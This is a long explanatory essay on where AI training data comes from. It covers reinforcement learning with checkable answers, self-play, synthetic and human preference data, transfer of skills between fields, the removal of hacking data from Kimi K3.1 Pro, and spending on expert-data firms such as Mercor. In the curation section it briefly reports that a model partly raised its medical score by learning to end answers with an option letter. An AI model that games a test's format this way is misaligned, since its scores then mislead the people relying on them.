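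In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model, R1-Zero, skipping imitation and going straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and simple rules checked the answer's correctness and format. Its success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and reached 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was used as its final answer. According to *LongZero* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable answers has since become the standard way to train models to reason.

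R1-Zero still relied on a great deal of human work. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and people had written the problems and supplied the answers. Pretraining also enabled the model to solve problems occasionally, which RL needs in order to work. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, which its reward rules didn't penalise. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek brought back several thousand worked examples. It also graded open-ended answers with models trained on human preferences.

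Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced later in 2025, removed the human-written problems as well. One model sets and solves three kinds of programming puzzle: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer. The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, or zero if the model never solves it. This favors puzzles that are hard but solvable. The only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

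Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which Alibaba had already trained on trillions of tokens of code and text. After further training only on coding exercises that the model generated itself, its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. The experiment shows that an extensively trained model can improve using exercises it generates, but it does not show that the model could have gained its initial abilities this way.

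*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested a more recent version of the idea with stricter controls. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, read sections of the manual for the programming language Lua, wrote short programs and predicted each program's output four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program joined a training set along with the output it printed when run. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on everything collected so far. Over three rounds, the training set grew to 2,100 programs and accuracy on a new exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7%.

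Unlike ordinary RL, this procedure lets the model learn from problems it has never solved, because running a program gives the right answer rather than only grading the model's attempt. That advantage doesn't extend to financial workbooks, because a computer can't execute a banker's request like a program to produce the finished workbook.

To test whether the repeated rounds mattered, Schröder also trained the original model once on 2,100 programs that it had proposed before any improvement. It scored 14.6%. The full loop scored 2.1 points higher, a difference too small to show that an improved model sets better problems. The loop also brought no gain on tasks in real code repositories or for an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a model can learn from exercises it creates, but it gives little evidence for the accelerating improvement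 that an intelligence explosion would need.

Researchers have also tried self-play without an automatic check. In R-Zero, one copy of a model poses problems, another answers them, and the most common answer counts as correct. Its progress levelled off. According to *SPADE*, a later system called PasoDoble improved for longer by drawing on pretraining text. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the models that set and attempt tasks, so that self-play can include open-ended work. But if the judge shares the other models' misconceptions, practice will reinforce them. In law or management, self-play can therefore improve a model's work by the judge's existing standards, but someone else has to correct errors in those standards.

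### Human judgements

One way to correct it is to ask people which of two answers is better. Companies have long collected such preferences to train chatbots, but a language model can make the same choices much more cheaply. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what the same money buys from each source. They estimate that a human preference costs about $1.30, based on what crowdworkers earned for an earlier dataset. To make a synthetic example, one model writes the conversation and both answers, and another picks the better answer. This costs about $0.01 per example for helpful conversation and $0.02 for summaries, so $200 buys about 150 human examples or nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations.

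In one experiment, researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on human data and on synthetic data separately. Another AI then compared the models' answers with reference answers. With synthetic data, the models came close to their best performance for $200 to $400, and spending more improved them little or made them worse. Human data did no better than synthetic data at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human examples, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up. For example, Llama-3.1-8B won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human summaries but 72% with synthetic ones.

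Splitting the money between the two sources nearly always produced worse models than spending it all on the better one. The choice of human data also made a large difference. One dataset, with preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments, left all three models worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments don't resemble an assistant's answers.

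Part of the synthetic data's advantage may come from the way it was measured. The models learned from one AI's preferences and were then judged by another AI, which might favour similar answers for reasons that people don't share. A check on 50 comparisons of helpfulness gives some reassurance. The judge agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. The model that wrote the synthetic conversations had also learned from human data, so much of what $200 bought was earlier human work, cheaply reproduced. The price of $0.01 leaves out the cost of training that model.

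The early plateau is probably more relevant to expert fields than the prices are. Banerjee and colleagues think it reflects the quality of the synthetic data, since a single small model wrote all of it. A stronger model might raise the plateau. But few people can tell whether a tax opinion is sound, whereas most can tell whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. If a specialist earns $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes to compare two opinions, $13,000 buys 260 comparisons instead of 10,000. A company would therefore have an even stronger reason to use an AI judge in the fields where it is least reliable.

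Another approach is to keep the human judge but ask fewer questions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Google DeepMind. In the standard approach, the original model writes all the answers and people choose between them before the model starts to learn. The new method updates the model after every 64 prompts, so the choices are always between its current answers. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks predict which answer people would prefer in each possible pair, and the method asks about the pair on which the networks disagree most. If a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, asking people to choose between "positive" and "Neutral" is more useful than asking them to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

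With the new method, a 9-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 20,000 choices to perform as well as it did with 200,000 under the standard approach, a measured gain of more than 10×. Asghari and colleagues also projected a 1,000× gain by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending both, predicting that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the old one. This projection extends the old method's curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested.

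No people made choices during the experiment either. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made them instead, and it also scored the final results. Real people are less consistent, so the gain might be smaller with them. Still, the experiment is some of the best evidence for Davidson's expectation that better algorithms can reduce the need for data, because both methods learned from the same reward model and differed only in which questions were used and how they learned.

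This approach suits fields without an automatic verifier better than self-play does, because a person still sets the standard. At $50 each, 200,000 expert comparisons would cost $10 million, and a tenfold saving would cut that to $1 million. But a comparison shows only which of two answers is better. If all 16 of the model's tax opinions miss the same recent court ruling, comparing them won't teach the model about it.

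### Human curation

People also decide which data a model should learn from. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this instead. Each agent searched the website Hugging Face for datasets and chose up to 40,000 examples to improve a small model in mathematics, coding, finance, medicine and science. After training, the agent saw the model's test results and tried again, for five rounds. Separate tests, which the agent never saw, measured the final result.

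The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across three starting models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and a third system lowered them slightly. In seven of nine cases, the model that did best in the agent's own tests came before the last round, so later choices often undid earlier gains.

In another version of the experiment, an agent still found the datasets, but a person chose the examples. The table compares the average scores on the five unseen tests with those of the best agent for each starting model.

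| Starting model | Before training | Best agent | Human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

Models trained with human supervision scored 2.5 points higher on average than those trained with the agent, but most of that lead comes from Ministral's mathematics score, which was 65.7 with human supervision and 34.6 with the agent. Without that result, the average lead would be about half a point. The human-supervised models did better in 8 of the 15 comparisons, including all three in finance, and worse in all three in science. These differences are too small to establish that people are generally better at choosing data.

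Wang and colleagues' logs suggest what the agents were doing wrong. In 49 of the 50 logged rounds, the agent chose its training data without opening a single example in full. One agent filled its budget with short mathematics solutions because more of them fitted, and the model's mathematics score fell by 20 points. After seeing the result, the agent switched to longer solutions in the next round, and the score rose above its earlier level. Mistakes like these look fixable, and better agents may soon stop making them.

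The recovery depended on a test that revealed the mistake. People had written exam questions for all five fields, including finance and medicine, so an agent could measure the effect of each choice within a round. The scores could still be misleading, since the largest relative gain, 63% in medicine, came partly from a model learning to end its answer with the letter of an option. For work such as negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward, a company would first need experts to create a test that reflects the job, because without one an agent could search thousands of datasets and not know which helped.

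## Evidence on whether skills transfer between fields

If experts have to write tests and practice tasks for every kind of work that lacks them, transfer between fields can greatly reduce how many kinds they need to cover. Suppose the economy consists of 1,000 kinds of work and an AI company has data on none of them. If training on one kind teaches a model nothing about the others, the company needs 1,000 datasets. If training on each kind also teaches the model to do 9 others, 100 datasets might be enough, and if it teaches 99 others, 10 might be enough.

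Those are minimums, because they assume that no two datasets cover the same type. In practice, a company is more likely to notice something its model can't do, build data for that, and see what else improves. If *U* types are still uncovered and the side benefits fall at random, a dataset that helps with *k* other types will on average cover this many new ones:

1 + *k* × (*U* − 1) / 999

| Other types each dataset covers | Fewest datasets possible | Datasets needed when fixing one failure at a time |
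|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 100 | about 255 |
| 99 | 10 | about 45 |

Transfer is a matter of degree. For example, training on leases might give a model half of what it needs for loan agreements. Experiments can measure how much of a model's skill carries over to a new field, which is a separate question from whether its training algorithm would work there.

### Which fields gain from training on others

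Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used RL to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in one of six fields: maths, coding, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained each model on 3,000 problems from its field and then tested it in all six.

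Maths, coding and science scores rose even when the model was trained on other fields, but logic, simulation and table scores improved much only when it was trained on those fields. Training on other fields helped with easy maths and coding tests, but helped much less with the AIME maths contest and a harder coding test.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. The pretraining data included a great deal of maths, code and science, so RL in almost any field could draw out the models' ability in those subjects. If they are right, transfer is weakest in fields that pretraining barely covered, which is where companies need it most. But they didn't measure how much of the pretraining data came from each field. Some of the tests where training in other fields didn't help were also among the hardest, which could also explain the lack of transfer, because RL has little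 to strengthen when a model almost never succeeds.

The same team then trained a model on all 92,000 of its problems and compared it with three models that other researchers had trained mostly on maths or science. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out the order of several items, the team's 7-billion-parameter version scored 39%. None of the other three scored above 1%, so their skill at maths barely helped with a task that also seems to depend purely on reasoning.

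Transfer was uneven even within a field, and the model learned to handle only the kinds of table it practised on. Its training problems included some from HiTab, a set of questions about tables, and it scored 74% on new HiTab questions, compared with 50–54% for competing models. Its training did not include FinQA, a set of questions about tables in company financial reports, and it scored 35% on those, no better than the models trained on maths.

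Training in one field can also hurt performance in another. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder maths problems in the training data, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on an easy coding test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on a mix of all six fields avoided most of this harm. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each field did about as well in every field as a model trained on that field alone, or better.

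The training method affects transfer as much as the field does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well at maths and found that most had not improved in other fields. They then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems alone. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model, while the other learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

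| Test | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Training by imitation improved the model's maths nearly as much as RL did, but it damaged other abilities, including coding and following instructions. RL changed the model's internal representations much less, which may be why it didn't damage those abilities. This adds a hidden cost to using expert trajectories, since a company that trains a model to imitate an accountant may then have to pay to restore abilities the model lost.

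Huan and colleagues measure transfer as the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in maths. For the RL model on other reasoning tests, the figure is about 80%, but it drops to about 15% without the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low base. The imitating copy improved as much on that test, so both models may only have learned to answer such questions in the expected form. The medical score rose by less than 3 points, while the AIME score rose by 43.

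### Agents that carry out long tasks

Exam questions are a poor guide to jobs, which involve many steps and changing situations. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four simulated settings and tested it in the other three. The settings were an online shop, household chores, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In early runs, the model got worse in the unfamiliar settings as it improved in the one it trained on.

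A training setting's resemblance to the target did not reliably predict how much it helped. Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than household chores did, although the chores involve much the same handling of objects. Liu and colleagues think the most useful settings give the model a lot of information at each step and require long plans. They tested the effect of information by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, and transfer improved. The evidence that long plans help is little more than a correlation across only four settings.

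The model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, even after extensive RL, so the researchers had to start it off with expert demonstrations. The demonstrations preserved its skill in the settings they covered but reduced it in settings they left out.

Larger models give more encouraging results. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling a library catalogue or planning a student's courses. None involved programming. The model's pass rate rose from 10% to 27.5% on new office tasks and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems in real software projects.

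In the records of one task, the original model had to calculate how often clicks led to shop visits. It divided the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, and noted that this was strange but continued. The trained model divided correctly. On the software problems, the share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests rose from 38% to 73% after training. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the same model improved by 5.3 points at customer service and 2.8 points at command-line work.

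These gains come from a single training run at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that its data is widely useful. The model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6 before RL, and may have picked up some of its careful habits from that model. Surge did not train a second copy on an equal amount of software data, so we can't tell how well an office task substitutes for a programming task.

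In a later Surge experiment with no imitation stage, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by RL on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). The model improved on all six outside coding tests, by 4.7 to 20 points. The largest gain was on programs that take hours to build, where it completed 5 of 20, up from 1, though every training task was far shorter.

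Before training, the median failed attempt on one of the six tests already passed 86% of the required checks. The model could program, but it missed a requirement or tested only the cases it had come up with. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model carried over "a way of finishing work" rather than domain knowledge.

The distinction between work habits and domain knowledge probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A model that has learned to reread its instructions and check its results should do better at almost any long task, including a tax return. But those habits won't teach it a tax rule it has never read, or how a particular inspector interprets the rule. In fields with good textbooks, a company may need little new data, because the model can get the knowledge from pretraining and the habits from RL in other fields. In fields that depend on unwritten knowledge,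 the model would gain only the habits.

Two more results fit this reading. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands improved by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software projects, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on calls to other tools. The gains in the other three areas appeared within the first ten steps of RL. So few steps can hardly have taught the model much about web search, and more likely drew out what it already knew. Training in artificial environments can evidently also help outside them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes RL on about 2,000 tool-using tasks from environments that a language model had written. The trained model improved by 7.8 points on a separate test of tool use and by 9.8 on retail customer service, while its scores in maths, science and coding held steady or rose slightly.

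Skill at learning from documents may transfer as well, which matters for Davidson's hope that AI will pick up new work by reading. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that practised maths by choosing what to look up in a textbook. They got better at searching for information and at applying unfamiliar material in other subjects. Models that were given fixed passages instead did worse on those tests than models with no such training. But every trained model got worse at carrying out set procedures, which is a large part of many jobs.

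### Removing one field's data from a frontier model

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot did something like a transfer experiment at a much larger scale. It removed hacking material from the training data of its new open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make the model less useful to attackers. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

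The new model therefore gained 48 points without the data aimed at that skill, or 83% of the 57.5 it would have gained with it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. The Kimi launch post describes much more RL than before, run jointly across "hundreds of downstream domains". The obvious interpretation is that practice in programming and other long tasks also made the model better at hacking, which would be strong transfer.

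There are several reasons to be careful with that 83%. Hacking is closely related to programming, since a person who can find a flaw to fix it is partway to exploiting it, and removing the material on attacks leaves all the ordinary debugging in place. The result is therefore little evidence about fields far from code, such as nursing. K3.1 Pro also inherited K3's pretraining, so taking material out of later training could not undo the base model's earlier training on security. The score was also close to its maximum, which makes the loss look small, but the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

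The 33% is also an awkward baseline, because K3 was unusually weak at hacking for such a capable model. In a British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 stages of a simulated attack, while the best US models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this to a US official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Those answers may have contained very little about hacking. If so, K3 is an example of weak transfer, because its general ability did not make up for the missing data. Perhaps the much broader RL in K3.1 Pro changed that, or some relevant data got past Moonshot's filter.

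In a clean experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that they would leave one field out of the second copy's training data. They would check how much material about that field remained in the data, then repeat the experiment with fields more and less similar to programming. Frontier companies could do this, but it would be expensive.

### What one environment per failure implies

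Much of the argument currently relies on how AI companies behave. Mechanize builds one environment per observed failure, which Reed takes as a sign that RL transfers weakly. He admits he may be mischaracterising RL, but he thinks the companies would have demonstrated strong generalisation by now if RL produced it.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar conclusion from the range of skills that companies pay to teach models. People don't practice every piece of software they might one day use. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be little point in training them on web browsers and Excel beforehand. An AI also doesn't need to make a consultant's slides to automate AI research, so companies that train models to make slides presumably doubt that the skill will develop without specific training.

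Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training set for each one.

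Companies' buying habits are weaker evidence about transfer than they look. In the last column of the table of 1,000 task types, the company builds one dataset for each failure it observes, whether it ends up needing 1,000 datasets or 45. A firm like Mechanize sees only the failures that transfer hasn't already fixed. Companies also have customers to satisfy this year, so they may pay for better slides now even if next year's model would have learned to make them anyway. Measuring transfer would require counting how many other failures disappear each time a company adds an environment. Surge's studies come closest to this, and they found that some other failures do disappear.

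Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks reinforcement learning (RL) today is where pretraining was in its early years. Early models trained on a narrow range of text didn't generalise well, and later models generalised better as developers broadened the data. He expects RL-trained models to improve in the same way when companies add more kinds of task. Patel pressed him on this repeatedly in an interview, and Reed found the analogy weak.

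The analogy is at least compatible with what Reed observes. Suppose the first 50 datasets each cover only their own type of task, but the model then knows enough that each new dataset covers 100 types. The company would need 60 datasets for all 1,000 types. Someone who checked the model after the fortieth dataset would see it learning one type of task per dataset, and would be wrong to expect that to continue.

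A little evidence supports such an effect. Cheng and colleagues gave their models two tests from outside the six fields. At 7 billion parameters, their broadly trained model did no better than the best of the narrower ones, but at 32 billion it came first on both tests, by a clear margin on one and a fraction of a point on the other. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro would be better evidence if the removal of hacking data had been cleaner. Neither result shows that a threshold exists or where it might be.

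Even if Amodei is right, broadening RL takes more work than broadening pretraining did. Developers broadened pretraining by downloading more of a web that already covered almost every subject, but somebody has to build the tasks and a verifier for each new RL field. If broad transfer required training on 50 fields, that work would hardly delay anyone, but if it required 5,000, Reed would be right in practice for a long time.

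In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt responds to people who told him that companies had so far done RL with poor environments and that good ones would soon produce a leap in progress. He argues that better environments were already behind much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvement would keep AI on its existing trend without speeding it up. In his view, steady trends consist of many advances that each feel enormous to the people making them, and progress would slow if the next one did not arrive.

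In response to objections, he argues that a company that suddenly puts more effort into environments takes it from other work that was nearly as useful. AI systems will help to build environments long before they can do it alone, so he expects their contribution to grow gradually. Model-written tasks like those behind *Rufus-Air* suggest that they have begun to help. He accepts that progress could eventually accelerate if AIs generate their own training environments, and that the move to RL and reasoning models probably pushed 2025 somewhat above trend. nostalgebraist found that Anthropic sped up in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale RL. This also suggests a jump, though one that came from the amount of RL and not necessarily from better environments.

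What it takes to stay on Greenblatt's trend depends on how well skills transfer, although his argument does not. If transfer stays weak, companies will have to add environments at a growing rate just to keep progress at the same pace, and AI will improve mainly in the fields they cover. If transfer grows stronger as the environments become more varied, each new environment will improve AI's skills more than the last, and progress could rise above the trend. Greenblatt considers that kind of breakthrough possible but unlikely.

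## What AI companies buy from human experts

AI companies keep buying environments, rubrics and demonstrations, and their spending is growing fast. The best-documented seller is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting service and now pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to test and teach AI models. Its customers paid it $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from companies that develop general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $760 million ten months earlier.

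In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. One of the investors was the chipmaker Nvidia. It also buys Mercor's services to develop its own open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*, so the valuation is partly a customer's judgement.

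Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, and smaller firms such as Mechanize and Trajectory Labs build RL environments. All of them earn more if AI companies believe experts are indispensable. Much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from these firms' essays, interviews and investor documents.

### What experts do and what it costs

Some experts grade model outputs. For example, a doctor reads a model's answer to a medical question and marks what is wrong with it. Other experts write tasks and rubrics and review one another's, as the bankers did for BankerToolBench. A model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails, so experts have to find tasks it passes only some of the time. Tasks that were worth buying in January may teach a better model nothing by December, so a company would have to keep buying them even if it never entered a new field.

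Carefully written tasks are expensive. The maintainers who wrote Cognition's FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each task, which would cost over $6,000 at the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers. Most of the work AI companies buy must cost much less. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The average of about $133 each is less than the bankers earned in an hour, so most of the contractors must earn far less per hour or work only briefly each day.

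*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's coverage, reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If experts in general were scarce, competition for them should have raised their pay and reduced Mercor's margin. The figures therefore don't look like a general shortage, although a change in what Mercor sells could also have raised the margin.

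A shortage of particular experts is more plausible. McIntyre of Trajectory Labs says there are only so many top specialists in attacks on AI models, and he warned in Transformer that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". He also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods, although that could change. McIntyre has a commercial reason to stress how hard his product is to make, but the researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about useless environments works at an AI lab, on the buyers' side.

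Mechanize argues that part-time contractors can't produce what frontier models now need, however many a company hires. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) contrast older datasets, which low-skilled workers labelled for a few dollars an hour, with tasks that a specialist works on for months. Their example is the infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. An environment that checks only whether a system works under controlled conditions will train a model to build fragile systems. To teach the whole job, the environment must also check whether the system survives the failure of one part, resists attack and copes with growth. They doubt that even highly skilled contractors can build such an environment if they work only occasionally.

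AI companies also prefer environments to fixed datasets, because an environment can still challenge models as they improve. The simulated software stays useful longer than the tasks inside it, which someone has to replace once the model always passes them.

Besiroglu and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, as historical evidence. It took more computation to train than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 learned from text and could write essays, translate and code. The comparison shows that training data limits which skills a model acquires. However, GPT-3 got its breadth mostly from web text that nobody had commissioned, so the example is poor evidence that further progress depends on full-time specialists. Mechanize sells environments built by such specialists, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

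Mercor has also moved towards environments. In July 2026, it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive had already backed Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), so customer demand may not be the only reason for the purchase.

AI models now do some of the work that these firms sell. Language models drafted rubric criteria for the bankers of BankerToolBench, and one wrote the practice environments behind *Rufus-Air*. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Contractors remain its largest cost, but Mercor expects their share to shrink. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, experts could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar that customers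 pay, compared with about 67 cents now. The forecast implies that experts' share will fall by about a third, although Foody tells customers that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Total payments to experts could still rise if sales grow quickly enough.

### Spending on data and on computation

AI companies spend far more on computation than on experts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In the same period, model developers together paid Mercor about $560 million, which is about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computation. That figure excludes payments to other sellers. Transformer estimates that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computation.

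Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's costs came to about $9.7 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Computation for research and training took $4.1 billion, and computation for serving customers took $2.7 billion. On these estimates, Anthropic spent less than $2.9 billion on buying data, because the remainder also had to cover staff, offices, marketing and everything else.

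Companies also use computation to generate data, including models' attempts at RL tasks and the grading of those attempts. Transformer cites research that found most research and development computation is spent on generating data and internal research rather than final training runs. It also mentions guesses that generating data takes about 20% of computation.

If that guess holds for Anthropic, the company alone would have spent $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion on generating data in the first half of 2026, two to three times what all model developers paid Mercor. Downing puts the cost of serving customers at less than a third of Anthropic's bill for that period. If the rest, about $6 billion, went on research and development, a fifth of it gives the lower figure. A fifth of the whole bill gives the higher one.

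The 20% figure is hard to check, partly because an RL run produces attempts and trains the model on them at the same time, so an accountant could count its cost as data or as training. Such estimates may become easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computation as one of three measures the public should be able to follow. The company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor all three.

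AI companies may spend only a small share on experts because more of their data would add little, or because companies can't buy good data any faster. If good data were for sale and another million dollars of it improved a model much more than another million dollars of chips, a company would shift money from chips to experts until the difference disappeared. McIntyre's account suggests that such data isn't always for sale in narrow specialities, but Mercor's rising margin suggests that it usually is in more ordinary fields.

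Spending on experts is growing about as fast as spending on computation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue grew about fourfold in ten months. Mercor may have won business from its rivals, so the whole market may have grown more slowly. But these figures support Bradley's objection that models of an intelligence explosion leave out a growing input from outside the AI companies.

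### Why pay for skills that a model might soon learn by itself

In December 2025, Patel built on his point about Excel and web browsers to challenge people who forecast human-level AI within a few years. He argued that paying to teach models such skills in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

Patel quoted Millidge, who compares the purchases to the era of expert systems, when engineers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs as rules. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples and train models to imitate the examples. Millidge took the effort this requires as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning", and moved his forecasts slightly later. Patel sees the problem most clearly in robotics, where developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

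One reply is that the data can pay for itself before a better learner arrives. If a set of finance tasks costs $5 million and brings in an extra $1 million of profit a month, the company recovers its money in five months, so it would buy the tasks even if it were certain that models would learn finance unaided a year later. No company can be certain of that, and for one that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computation, some expert data is a small expense that reduces the risk from a late breakthrough.

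Patel's essay also considers the reply that companies need today's clumsy form of RL to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn as people do. Patel is skeptical because the automated researcher would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, while lacking learning abilities that children have.

The joke is a little unfair, because a system that learns inefficiently can still find a method that learns efficiently. Evolution is extremely slow and wasteful, yet it produced the human brain. When Patel wrote the essay, he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. His newer forecast, that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, fits this reply better. The reply explains why companies buy programming and research tasks better than it explains why they buy lessons in making slides.

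Companies may also be spending more because they are trying to teach their models more. If a company taught its models 10 occupations one year at $100 million each, and 100 occupations the next year at $30 million each, its bill would triple from $1 billion to $3 billion even though the cost per occupation fell by 70%. We can't tell from Mercor's revenue whether models are getting harder to teach, because it doesn't show how many skills companies bought or how well the models learned each one.

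Some of Mercor's future growth will probably come from new buyers. According to 茄子, Mercor lists Citi and other financial firms as customers, and expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. It expects developers to account for less than a third of revenue by 2030. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese developers.

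Foody's case for selling to ordinary companies resembles Patel's point about the biologist and her slides. Foody argues that an AI agent needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. If that is right, even a model that had mastered accounting would need to learn each new employer's practices. A human accountant must learn them too, but she does so in her first weeks without anyone building a training set. Mercor sells companies tests and training because current models can't reliably learn this way, and it would lose much of this business if they could.

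Patel's dilemma is strongest against people who think models will, within months, learn on the job as well as employees do. A company that believed this would let its contracts lapse. Meta did suspend its work with Mercor in 2026, but 茄子 attributes that to a security breach. Companies' growing spending is easier to reconcile with a forecast of three or four years, because most purchases would have paid for themselves by then.

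### How much of the economy expert-made tasks cover

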